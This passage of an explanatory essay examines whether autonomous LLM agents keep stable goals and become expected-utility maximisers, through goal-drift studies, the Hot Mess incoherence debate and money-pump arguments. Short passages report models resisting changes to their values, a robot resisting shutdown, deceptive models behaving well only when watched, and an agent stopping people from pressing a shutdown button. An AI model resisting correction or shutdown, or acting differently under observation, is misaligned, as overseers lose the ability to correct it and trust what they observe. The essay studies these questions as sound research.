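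Keeping the goal in the notes may not be enough either. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways of losing a goal. In "commitment drift", the goal is missing from the text that the model reads later. In "binding drift", the text still contains both the goal and the thing it concerns, but the model no longer connects them. For example, if the agent's notes mention two hospitals and an instruction to support "the hospital", the agent might start paying the wrong one. Copying the goal into every session would help with commitment drift. To prevent binding drift, the instruction should include the hospital's name and account number.

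*ContextEcho* (2026) measured how models' personas changed over long coding sessions. Some models' tone and descriptions of themselves changed substantially, while their answers to plainly factual questions hardly changed. Replacing the long history with a summary, known as compaction, did not reliably undo these changes. But the models were mostly reading sessions that another model had produced, so the benchmark shows less about how each model would change over its own work.

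### Goals that the agent can change

In the investment tests, researchers assigned the goals. An AI agent that works for itself may have chosen its own goal. That goal could be more stable than an assigned one, because it suits the model's existing tendencies, or less stable, because the agent is free to choose again.

The nearest test from 2026 is in *MicroVerse*, by Ng, Joshi and colleagues. They placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated world where an agent died if it ran out of water. Each agent began with a written profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, along with an editable copy. Once an agent had gathered enough important memories, the model received both versions and either revised the copy or left it unchanged.

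Few agents revised their profiles in the short runs. Even when the agents needed the fewest memories to trigger a review, only five of the 25 made a change within 40 time steps. When they needed nearly four times as many, only one did. About half the agents in these runs died, so some could not have lived long enough to revise their profiles.

In longer runs, the agents adopted 111 new moral boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Another, which had started with a ruthless character, resolved not to use spiritual language to hide a desire for power. Competition over water seems unlikely to produce such changes, and Claude's training is a plausible source. But the prompt also encouraged them, because it included each agent's old and current profiles and a question about whether it had changed. Ng and colleagues note that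 they can't tell these explanations apart without a group of agents with no assigned character.

The study measured what agents wrote about themselves, not whether they behaved differently afterwards. One agent revised its profile five times without completing a trade. The researchers also wrote the agents' starting goals, so the experiment tests whether an agent keeps a goal it is free to change. This is close to a freebooter's situation but not the same.

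The earlier experiments with agents that chose their own tasks provide little evidence about whether a goal lasts. Szeider's agents all developed a regular cycle of planning and reflection without being told to, but their runs were too short to test this. Nachkov and colleagues' agent produced the most varied tasks when it saved each task with its actions and the outcome. For an agent with a long-term goal, such variety could be progress or drift, depending on whether the tasks served the same goal.

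*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looked for goals in internal representations that last while a model writes many tokens. The models it studied didn't consistently keep pursuing a goal after a disturbance, so finding such a representation is not enough to show that an agent will keep pursuing its goal when, for example, a payment page breaks.

Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without any prompt telling them to. The theory that agents guard their goals would predict this behaviour.

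### Whether repeated runs fail in the same way

An agent can keep its goal and still act on it unreliably. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They used a standard statistical result that splits a model's average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

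Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from one run to the next. The share of the error that comes from variance is

error-incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time. A score of 1 means its answers are right on average and all the error comes from variation between runs.

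For a task that an agent either passes or fails, a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the target is 1. If the example agent completes a payment in 90% of runs, its average score is 0.9, which is 0.1 below the target. The squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01, and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

| Success rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
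| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

On a single pass/fail task, an agent with success rate p has an error of 1 − p and a variance of p(1 − p). Its error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is therefore p, so a more reliable agent has a higher error-incoherence. The measure describes the kind of errors an agent makes, not how often it makes them.

The measure is more informative over several tasks. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success with each of ten payment pages, while another always succeeds with nine of them and always fails with the tenth. Both succeed 90% of the time, but the first has an error-incoherence of 0.9 and the second has 0. Retrying a failed page will usually work for the first agent but never for the second, whose failures an observer could predict perfectly after seeing a few of them.

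### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, the MMLU exam, real software problems and questions about safety, such as whether a model would want to survive. Their most robust finding was that error-incoherence rose on all the tasks as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

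Models tend to reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts in which a model happened to reason for longer than usual had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones. But when the researchers deliberately allowed models more reasoning, error-incoherence usually fell slightly. An observer therefore can't assume that limiting the example agent's reasoning would make it more predictable.

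Larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on hard ones it stayed about the same or rose. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the models learned the correct target before they could reach it reliably.

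That last experiment bears most directly on whether an agent maximises something, because the imitated algorithm is an optimiser. A larger model in this setting would look like an agent that has the right utility function but makes mistakes when acting on it. A Thurstonian model could describe a single choice by such an agent quite well, but it would do worse over a long series of actions, because an early mistake can change all the choices that follow.

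Combining several attempts reduces the variance. Suppose the example agent picks the better of two projects 70% of the time. If it makes the choice five times independently and goes with the majority, it will be right about 84% of the time. It can do this only before it sends a payment, and Hägele and colleagues note that the method may be impractical for agents whose actions can't be undone.

### The dispute over the results

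The paper drew criticism almost immediately. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected to the paper's measure, its reporting of the results and its conclusions about future AI.

RobertM's main complaint about the measure was that "incoherence", the paper's original term, suggests a confused agent that can't pursue a goal. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 1, even though it would hardly ever go wrong and could be extremely good at pursuing its goal. A broken model that always gave the same wrong answer would score 0. The pass/fail calculation supports the complaint, since an agent that behaves properly in 99% of runs and steals the hospital's money in the other 1% has an error-incoherence of 0.99, even though all its failures are thefts.

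RobertM argued that the paper's summary emphasised the cases in which larger models were more incoherent, although in most experiments size made no difference or helped. For example, the error-incoherence of Google's Gemma 3 models fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. RobertM also thought that the imitation experiment provided almost no evidence about dangerous goals, because a small model that fails to follow the algorithm lacks the ability, not the inclination.

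Hägele and colleagues had also argued that very few of all possible dynamical systems (systems that change over time according to fixed rules) act as optimisers, so nobody should expect an AI to become one without considerable effort. RobertM, quoting Claude, answered that very few of them write grammatical English either, and that companies are making this kind of effort. Hägele and colleagues later replied that the comparison was correct and was their point, since almost every useful property of such a system takes work to produce. That seems right, but it means the argument gives no reason to think reliable optimisation is harder to train than any other useful property.

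In their first reply to RobertM, Hägele and colleagues agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They also acknowledged that some of their writing had overstated the implications of their results, especially for superintelligence. Their revised blog post uses "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent". It calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures, rather than "evidence", and adds a paragraph on limitations. But one caption still describes larger and more intelligent systems as "often more incoherent in their errors".

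They defended their main findings, replying that error-incoherence had risen with intelligence in two of their three kinds of experiment on scale, and that the effect of task length was extremely robust. They also rejected RobertM's charge that the paper had assumed away deceptive AI. They argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would consistently produce the wrong outcome, so its errors would appear as bias.

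That answer works only if the test includes the situations in which the model misbehaves. A deceptive model that behaved well whenever researchers were watching would make few errors in their experiments, whether from bias or variance, so they could learn nothing about its plans from the split between the two.

A second post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* (2026), questioned what the experiments could show about models, rather than the definition. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a longer one could support several. If so, longer reasoning would produce more varied answers because of the question, whichever model answered. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. The small improvement from deliberately allowing more reasoning fits this objection, since it suggests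 that length isn't what makes the errors vary.

If the example agent has reasoned about a decision for much longer than usual, its errors are likely to be harder to predict, whether the cause is the model or the question. The cause therefore matters less to someone who only wants to predict a freebooter. It matters more for making the agent reliable, because a better model might not help if the question is the problem.

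### Checking an agent that has no right answers

Error-incoherence can only be measured against a correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can measure about open-ended goals. If the example agent funds research in some runs and the hospital in others, an observer can measure how much the runs differ, but can't divide the error into bias and variance without first deciding which the agent should fund.

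The observer could copy the agent's files into a simulation with imaginary money and run ten copies for six simulated months, offering each one the same gambles every month. Changes in the average of the ten indifference points would show drift, and their spread would show how far the copies had diverged. Some copies should start from the real agent's current memory files and others from its original ones. The difference between the two groups would show how much the agent's record was affecting it.

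Suppose all ten copies begin by valuing research as much as a 60% chance of a donation, and after six months the equivalent chance ranges from 40% to 80% across the copies. The average might still be 60%, but the copies would now disagree about whether to take a 70% chance of a donation over research. The observer could still predict that the real agent would take a 90% chance and refuse a 30% chance.

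## Judging the argument that inconsistent agents can be exploited

The tests so far found that current models' preferences are only roughly consistent. The argument that Shah was answering predicts that more capable agents will nevertheless be expected-utility maximisers. Shah disputed its last step, from consistent preferences to goals. The earlier steps are:

1. If an agent's preferences break the axioms of expected utility theory, somebody can lead it into a sure loss through trades that it accepts willingly.
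2. Advanced agents will avoid sure losses.
3. Advanced agents will therefore have consistent preferences, and people can model them as expected-utility maximisers.

Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), where he tried to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities instead of assuming the axioms. One conclusion he drew from the same theory (Omohundro 2008) was that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers were very careful. The fullest popular statement of the argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but argues that a powerful AI will look consistent to humans if they can't see any way in which it is defeating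 its own aims.

### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose the example agent prefers a donation (H) to research (R), research to computing (C), and computing to a donation, which breaks Transitivity. It holds a voucher for a donation, and a trader offers to exchange vouchers for one cent per swap. The agent pays a cent to swap the donation for computing, another to swap computing for research, and a third to swap research for a donation. It now has the voucher it started with and three cents less, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which is called a money pump. Yudkowsky calls the agent's behaviour a dominated strategy, because the agent would have done strictly better by refusing every swap.

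An agent that knows about all three swaps beforehand can avoid the loss, provided the trader stops as soon as the agent refuses one. It can use backward induction, reasoning from the last swap to the first. It would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave it with a donation and three cents less. It would rather keep the computing, so it stops after the first swap. It has then made an ordinary purchase, paying one cent for something it prefers to a donation.

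The philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a pump that also works on agents with foresight, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). The trader announces three offers, and accepting any of them ends the series:

1. Pay one cent and keep the donation.
2. Swap the donation for research.
3. Swap the donation for computing.

At the third offer, the agent would take the computing. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it with computing, so it would accept and take the research. Refusing the first offer would then leave it with research, while accepting would get it a donation at a cost of one cent. The agent therefore pays if it prefers a donation to research by more than a cent. If it had refused all three offers, it would have kept the donation for free.

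The agent loses its cent on the first move, so the argument doesn't have to assume that the agent would still reason well if it had made a mistake. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* explains that an older money pump for agents with foresight depended on that assumption.

The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to Gustafsson that the agent could decide to refuse every offer and stick to that decision, a strategy philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson answers that the agent will still prefer computing to a donation when the third offer comes, and that choosing against that preference would then be irrational. If the agent has changed its preference to fit the plan, it has given up the cycle, as Gustafsson argues it should.

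That answer is about rationality, but people who want to predict a freebooter need to know what it will do. An instruction in SOUL.md to refuse any series of swaps that could bring the agent back to where it started would protect its money, whether or not following the instruction is rational. Its choices would still form a cycle if it were offered one pair at a time.

The argument also needs a limit on which outcomes count as different. If "a donation after a round trip" is a different outcome from "a donation", an agent that pays three cents for the trip may be getting what it wants. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if it would be irrational to prefer one to the other. An observer who fixed the list of outcomes in advance has already set such a limit.

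### Options the agent cannot compare

Completeness is much harder to defend. Suppose the example agent can't compare a research project (R) with a donation (H), and still can't when $10 is added to R. It holds R and $10, and a trader offers it H for both. It has no preference, so it may accept. The trader then offers R alone for H, and again it may accept. It now has R without the $10, which is worse by its own standards than what it started with.

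But the agent could have refused either swap without acting against any of its preferences, and the trader might have been left with research and $10 in exchange for a donation. In the money pump for cyclic preferences, the agent's own preferences require it to pay.

An agent might try to avoid exploitation by never swapping things it can't compare. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) discusses an agent that prefers whichever pizza topping it already has and so never trades. Wentworth once argued that this agent wasn't necessarily making a mistake, but now thinks that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies.

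Refusing trades can leave an agent worse off. Suppose that in January someone offers the example agent treatment for ten more patients in exchange for one hour of research, and in February ten more hours of research in exchange for one patient's treatment. If it refuses both offers because it can't compare patients with research, it ends up with nine fewer patients treated and nine fewer hours of research than if it had accepted both. Wentworth and Lorell picture such an agent as a group of subagents with different aims, which could sign a contract to accept such trades. They conclude that a system that avoids dominated choices will, with probability 1, end up without a strong form of incompleteness.

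In a similar example from Yudkowsky, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget wants to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator spends $1,000,000 on a transplant for one child but turns down $10,000 of hygiene training that would save a hundred lives, moving the money to the training would save more people. When no such move would save more people, the administrator is spending as though there were a single price on a life. Similarly, an administrator who cares about several groups of patients and wastes no money will spend as though there were some rate of exchange between the groups.

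No exchange rate between patients and research hours is consistent with the example agent's refusal of both offers. Accepting only the January offer is consistent with any rate at which one patient is worth at least ten hours of research, and accepting only the February offer with any rate at which one hour is worth at least ten patients. Neither of these choices is wasteful, so an agent with no settled view of the rate could make either, and it might make the other if it met the same two offers again from a fresh start.

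### Theorems that assume the axioms

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem establishes the first premise, although writers on AI safety had often cited "coherence theorems" as proof of it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem show what follows if an agent satisfies certain axioms, and neither involves loss or exploitation. Dutch book theorems do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

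In a review posted under Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the reviewer complains that people who have heard only of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem misunderstand the debate, and points to other theorems, including the complete class theorem. A policy is dominated if another does better in some circumstances and worse in none. By the complete class theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of nonzero probabilities over the possible circumstances.

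For example, the example agent might find a payment page that could be genuine or a scam, and its policies might have these utilities:

| Policy | If the page is genuine | If it is a scam |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in full | 10 | 0 |
| Pay half | 5 | 3 |
| Wait | 3 | 8 |

Neither paying in full nor waiting beats paying half in both cases, but tossing a coin between them does, with averages of 6.5 and 4. As the theorem implies, no probability that the page is genuine makes paying half the best choice. Paying half is at least as good as paying in full only if that probability is 37.5% or less, and at least as good as waiting only if it is about 71% or more.

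By the complete class theorem, an agent that avoids dominated policies acts as if it assigned probabilities. But the theorem starts from a table that already contains a utility for each result. If the agent can't compare some of these results, it has no single set of numbers to put in the table, and the calculation can't begin. Thornley objects that the theorem assumes Completeness and Transitivity, which the exploitation argument was supposed to establish.

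Yudkowsky replied that money pumps could supply the missing axioms. An agent that violates Transitivity can be exploited through circular trades. If an agent violates Completeness because it can't compare two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a pump, and the agent won't object. Yudkowsky said that combining these pumps with the complete class theorem produces at least one coherence theorem.

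Thornley answered that the circular trades rule out cycles but do not establish Transitivity, because an agent can break the axiom without a cycle. The example agent might prefer H to R and R to C, but have no preference between H and C. *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012) and *A Money-Pump for Acyclic Intransitive Preferences* (Gustafsson 2010) had already noted this gap in the classic argument.

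If the agent has no preference between H and C because it is indifferent, a trader can still make money. Starting with C, the agent pays two cents for R and two more for H. It then trades H for C plus one cent, because the extra cent breaks the tie. It now has C again and is three cents poorer. But if the agent can't compare H with C, the extra cent may not make it prefer C, so it doesn't have to make the last swap. The trader could instead let it choose between H and C, hope that it picks C, and then sell it R and H for a cent each. An agent with foresight would see that picking C leads to H less two cents, and would pick H at the start.

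Thornley proposed that agents that violate Completeness follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one they turned down earlier. When the example agent took the donation, it turned down research plus $10. Research alone is worse than research plus $10, so the agent keeps the donation and has lost nothing by its own standards.

The rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent gave up X and now has to choose between Y and Z. It prefers Y to Z, but the rule excludes Y because Y is worse than X. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Since both options are worse than X, an agent that had reasoned backwards would not have given X up.

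Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded, and said that a rock can't be exploited either, because it has no preferences. The challenge was to describe something powerful that had gaps in its preferences and still wasted nothing. One candidate is an agent that prefers one plan to another only if the first treats at least as many patients and funds at least as much research, and does more of at least one. If the agent also follows Thornley's rule, it can pursue both aims without an exchange rate between them, however intelligent it is.

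### Gustafsson's pump for Completeness

Gustafsson rejects that kind of rule because the original research and $10 are a sunk cost by the time the trader offers research for the donation. The agent should consider only its preference between the remaining options, and it has none, so taking the research would be no mistake. The mistake must have been accepting the first swap, which could lead to something worse than research and $10 but not to anything better, so a cautious agent will refuse it.

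A trader can exploit this caution with four offers, all announced in advance. Accepting any of them ends the series. The agent again starts with research and $10, and the small sums involved don't help it compare research with a donation.

| Offer | What the agent has if it accepts |
|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 to be left alone | Research and $9 |
| 2. Pay $2 to be left alone | Research and $8 |
| 3. Swap everything for a donation | The donation |
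| 4. Swap everything for a donation that is $1 smaller | The smaller donation |

At the fourth offer, the agent can't compare the smaller donation with what it has, so it might take either. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with the smaller donation, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the full donation, so it would accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between a donation and research with $8, and again it might take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with research and $8, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to research and $9. So the cautious agent accepts the first offer and pays $1, even though it could have kept all $10 by refusing every offer.

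An agent that follows Thornley's rule doesn't need this caution. It can plan to refuse all four offers, and if it reaches the fourth, it will refuse the smaller donation because it has already turned down the full one. Gustafsson grants that the pump would fail if rationality required agents to keep to a plan unless they preferred to depart from it, but sees nothing irrational in departing without that preference.

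Even if Gustafsson is right about that, the argument about AI has to show that agents will depart from such plans, not just that they may. A designer could build an agent to keep to them, or an agent could start doing so after losing money. Gustafsson also sets aside how likely an agent is to meet such a trader, on the grounds that being rational shouldn't depend on luck, but a forecast of what a freebooter will do has to take that likelihood into account.

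The dispute over Completeness also affects the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for Transitivity and the full Independence axiom assume Completeness, as does a weaker argument for Continuity.

### Petersen's proof that gaps can be safe

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turned a rule like Thornley's into a method for choosing whole plans, and proved that an agent using it will avoid both forced and voluntary sure losses. The agent discards any plan that is worse than another available one. It then breaks ties by avoiding plans that are worse than one it could have chosen earlier. If it knew about both the January and February offers, it would never plan to refuse both, because accepting both gives it more patients and more research.

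The proof doesn't require Completeness or Transitivity, but it does require that the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, even if all the other steps are indifference. If there is no uncertainty, even a short-sighted agent that meets this condition can't be forced into a loss, but it has to look ahead to be sure of avoiding voluntary losses. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) likewise conclude that arguments that use small improvements to reveal incomplete preferences need not show any problem for rational choice.

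A remaining worry is that an agent will fill in the gaps in its preferences as it trades. Each option it turns down restricts its later choices, so after enough trades it might behave just like an expected-utility maximiser. Petersen calls this trammelling, and compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the water, we can predict where it will stop, but it could equally well have gone to the hay. Petersen argues that if an agent knows what choices may lie ahead, its later behaviour only carries out a plan it was free not to pick.

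Unexpected options can restrict the agent's choices further, but Petersen proved a limit to this under some conditions, including the absence of chance events. Suppose the example agent can rank hospitals against each other and research projects against each other, but can't rank any hospital against any project. However many offers it receives, its past choices will always leave it free to choose between at least two options.

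Wentworth objected that this only moves the trammelling to the start, when the agent picks a plan. From then on, the agent behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Thornley had hoped to use incomplete preferences to build agents that let people shut them down, but Wentworth feared that if an agent picked a plan in which nobody pressed the shutdown button, it would then actively stop people from pressing it.

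A utility function fitted to the first part of an agent's run might predict the rest of that run well but fail to predict another run. A fresh copy of the agent with the same files could pick a different plan, even though the agent's preferences had not changed.

### Independence and updateless agents

The pump for Independence uses a coin toss. Suppose the example agent prefers a guaranteed research project to a gamble with a 70% chance of a donation and a 30% chance of computing. But if it will get its choice only when a coin lands heads, and computing when it lands tails, it prefers the gamble. It then prefers a 35% chance of a donation to a 50% chance of research, with computing otherwise in both cases, much like the people in Allais's example.

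The agent holds a ticket for a 70% chance of a donation if a coin lands heads. A trader offers to go away for one cent. If the agent refuses and the coin lands heads, the trader will offer a certain research project in exchange for the 70% chance of a donation, and the agent knows it would accept. Refusing to pay would therefore leave it with a 50% chance of research, which it likes less than its ticket, so it pays the cent. It could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers.

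Gustafsson's argument for this pump requires foresight but not Completeness. It supports only a weak form of Independence, in which mixing the same third option into two others never reverses a strict preference between them.

The pump works because the agent's choice changes when the coin lands heads. Before the toss it wanted to keep the gamble, but afterwards it considers only the possibilities that remain. An updateless agent decides in advance what to do after each possible observation, then does it, so the possibilities that an observation rules out still affect its choice. It would decide before the toss to keep the gamble, and would still keep it after heads. According to Petersen, updatelessness is an informal version of resolute choice.

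Some AI alignment researchers reject Independence as a requirement for advanced agents. They argue that an agent able to reflect on how it makes decisions would choose to be updateless, and that the usual arguments for utility functions assume agents stop caring about possibilities that an observation has ruled out.

It can make sense to still care about a possibility that didn't happen. Suppose the example agent is indifferent between a donation and research, but prefers to toss a coin so that the hospital and the researchers have an equal chance. This preference violates Independence, which requires the toss to be exactly as good as research for certain. If the coin lands on research, an agent that considers only what is still possible will want to toss again, and a trader could charge it a cent for every toss. An updateless agent accepts the result because the hospital has already had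 its chance.

But an updateless agent may still satisfy Independence. Suppose somebody can reliably predict what the example agent will do, and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask the agent for $100. If tails, they give it $10,000, but only if it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent that wants money will pay after heads, even though paying can no longer gain it anything.

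This is consistent with Independence, even though keeping the $100 is better on its own but worse as part of the whole gamble. The axiom applies only when both gambles include the same third option, and here the prize for tails depends on what the agent would do after heads. The agent is maximising expected money over policies. An observer could model it with an ordinary utility function by treating whole policies, not single payments, as the options.

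We also don't know whether trained AI systems will be updateless. A freebooter could imitate updatelessness by writing its policy in its files before the toss. But if the model read the policy in its next session, saw that the coin had landed heads and reconsidered, the money pump would work again.

Incomplete preferences make Independence harder to defend. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, considers the principle that if one lottery is better than another, at least one of its prizes must be better than one of the other's. Complete preferences satisfy this principle, but preferences that are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes can't satisfy both it and Independence.

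Suppose the example agent, which has gaps in its preferences, must choose between two tickets for a coin toss. The first pays for a donation on heads and research on tails. The second pays for research plus $1 on heads and a donation plus $1 on tails. The second ticket gives the same chances of slightly better prizes, but the agent can't compare the two tickets' prizes whichever way the coin lands. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that the agent should prefer the second ticket anyway. An agent that only compared the prizes for heads and for tails separately could choose either, so an observer would need to know how an agent compares lotteries, as well as which prizes it prefers, to predict its choice.

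### The axioms that survive

Even Gustafsson has only what he calls almost a money pump for Continuity. Suppose the example agent prefers certain research to any gamble with the slightest chance of ending up with computing, and would pay at least $5 to get a certain donation instead of research. It would then pay $5 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of getting computing instead of a donation, and would pay the same if that chance were a thousand times smaller. This is a poor bargain, but the agent gets a slightly better chance of a donation for its money, so it hasn't suffered a sure loss.

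The table shows how an agent could avoid exploitation without satisfying each requirement.

| Requirement | How an agent can break it safely |
|---|---|
| No cycles (part of Transitivity) | Look ahead and keep to a plan, even against its preference at the time |
| The rest of Transitivity | Look ahead, if the missing preference is a gap and not indifference |
| Completeness | Look ahead and remember which options it has turned down |
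| Independence | Decide on a policy before the chance event and keep to it afterwards |
| Continuity | No special method needed, though it may pay a lot to remove tiny risks |

The ban on cyclic preferences has the strongest support, because an agent with such preferences can protect itself only by acting against what it currently prefers. Independence has similar support if agents reconsider their plans after each observation, but much less if they are updateless. Completeness has the weakest support, because an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation without ever acting against a preference. An agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser could therefore avoid every sure loss, so the argument's first premise is false.

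Today's freebooters may lack the foresight and memory that these escapes require. Suppose the example agent swaps research and $10 for a donation on Monday, but writes only "swapped research for a donation" in its notes. On Friday a trader offers it research alone for the donation. The agent couldn't tell from its notes that accepting would leave it $10 worse off than on Monday, so it might accept. If its notes included the $10, it could apply Thornley's rule and refuse. An observer who saw only that refusal might conclude that the agent preferred donations to research, when it still couldn't compare them.

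## Judging whether training and competition produce utility maximisers

An agent can avoid every sure loss without maximising expected utility, but most future agents might still become maximisers if something pushed them that way. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) suggested three ways this could happen: agents could correct their own preferences, their makers could correct those preferences, or consistent agents could outcompete the rest.

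### Agents that correct themselves

Shah pointed out that even a robot that only twitches maximises some utility function. Grace accepts this, but replies that an agent isn't consistent just because an observer can describe its behaviour as maximising a utility function. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars, one enjoying the rest and the other unable to agree whether to climb a mountain or go swimming. Neither car is moving, but we would expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

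Grace also imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing to evenings only. It now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. The assistant may have wanted exactly that series of purchases, but if it wants its user to have both a good membership and more money, and it can notice what it has done, it has a reason to change how it decides.

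Grace expects an agent that corrects itself to end up with preferences close to its original ones. A creature that is indifferent between trading ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one, or any number in between, will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to start preferring one particular sequence of trades. It will also stop undoing its own work, so it will push harder towards what it already wanted. Grace concludes that self-correction probably makes agents more goal-directed.

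The ball example is less convincing than it looks, because a creature that accepts any price between ten and fifteen may have a gap in its preferences. An agent that remembers what it has turned down can keep such a gap without losing anything, so it would have no waste to correct and no reason to settle on twelve.

Self-correction can also stop well short of full consistency. If the example agent added a rule against circular swaps to SOUL.md, the rule would protect its money without setting an exchange rate between donations and computing.

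Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the force is. Humans still make the choices that Allais described, despite having had hundreds of thousands of years to improve. The argument may not apply at all to an agent that has habits but nothing like preferences.

### When consistency costs too much

Bales (2023) argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that the drawbacks of removing every exploitable weakness from an agent would probably outweigh the benefits, although its makers might be expected to do so.

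The savings are small because a money pump works only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Someone in that position can often exploit the agent more easily in another way, such as by lying to it. Consistent preferences wouldn't stop the example agent from paying a scammer who has a convincing web page.

Becoming consistent takes computing time, which grows quickly as an agent distinguishes more possible situations, and development work that could have gone into something more useful, such as a better understanding of markets. Bales adds a less obvious drawback for an agent that builds its own successor. Suppose the example agent has cyclic preferences, including one for computing over a donation. If it makes its successor consistent by reversing that preference, the successor may pay to swap computing for a donation. The original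 agent would see this as paying for something worse.

In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 trades a month, and checking a trade against its other preferences costs one cent. Each month there is a 2% chance that a trader will find a cycle in those preferences and take $50, an average loss of $1. Checking every trade would cost $10 a month, while checking only the 30 largest would cost 30 cents and prevent 90% of the loss.

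| Policy | Cost of checking | Average loss to traders | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Check every trade | $10.00 | $0 | $10.00 |
| Check the 30 largest trades | $0.30 | $0.10 | $0.40 |

The cheapest policy leaves the agent inconsistent about small trades. Checking everything would be cheapest only if the average loss without checks rose above $97 a month.

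Companies seem to have made a similar choice. A board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even if every member's preferences are consistent, yet boards in very competitive industries still vote this way. Bales also mentions evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, perhaps because humans' more complicated preferences give them more ways to be inconsistent. Bales calls these comparisons suggestive at most.

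This leaves the weaker prediction that the threat of exploitation will push AI systems some way towards expected-utility maximisation, mainly in situations they often meet or where somebody is likely to exploit them. A utility function might therefore predict a freebooter's large, routine payments well but its unusual ones badly.

### Training on long tasks

Developers put far more effort into making models finish long tasks than into making their preferences consistent. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that an AI that gets better at such tasks will behave more as though it wants things. By "wanting" an outcome, he means bringing it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever happens inside the system. People might say that a blender wanted to blend apples if it spat out oranges,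 crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

He reasons that nobody can plan for everything that might go wrong in a long project, so a system has to deal with each surprise and then return to its target. A system that changed targets at every obstacle would rarely finish anything.

If he is right, the pressure has been growing. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, reports that the length of software task that AI systems complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. It reached about sixteen hours in May 2026. Some evidence also suggests that flexibility matters. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* found that scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-Bench, a set of real software problems. But better models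 tend to do better on most tests, so the correlation doesn't show that adaptability causes the higher SWE-Bench scores.

Commenters under Soares's post objected that being able to pursue a goal is different from having one. A chess program plans many moves ahead but does nothing if its opponent tips over the board. A language model may be equally good at finding ways to achieve different goals, so people can change what it pursues by changing the prompt. One reply was that a scaffold can repeatedly prompt such a model for the next step, so that the system keeps pursuing one goal even if the model has none. This describes a freebooter quite well, because its prompt includes SOUL.md, and if nobody else can edit that file, others can't easily give it a new goal.

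Soares also doubts that a trained system will want exactly what its developers rewarded. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented birth control. They wanted food, warmth and admiration, which had led to more descendants in earlier conditions. Levine makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its actions. The score is an explicit objective, but the model often doesn't pursue it in a new environment.

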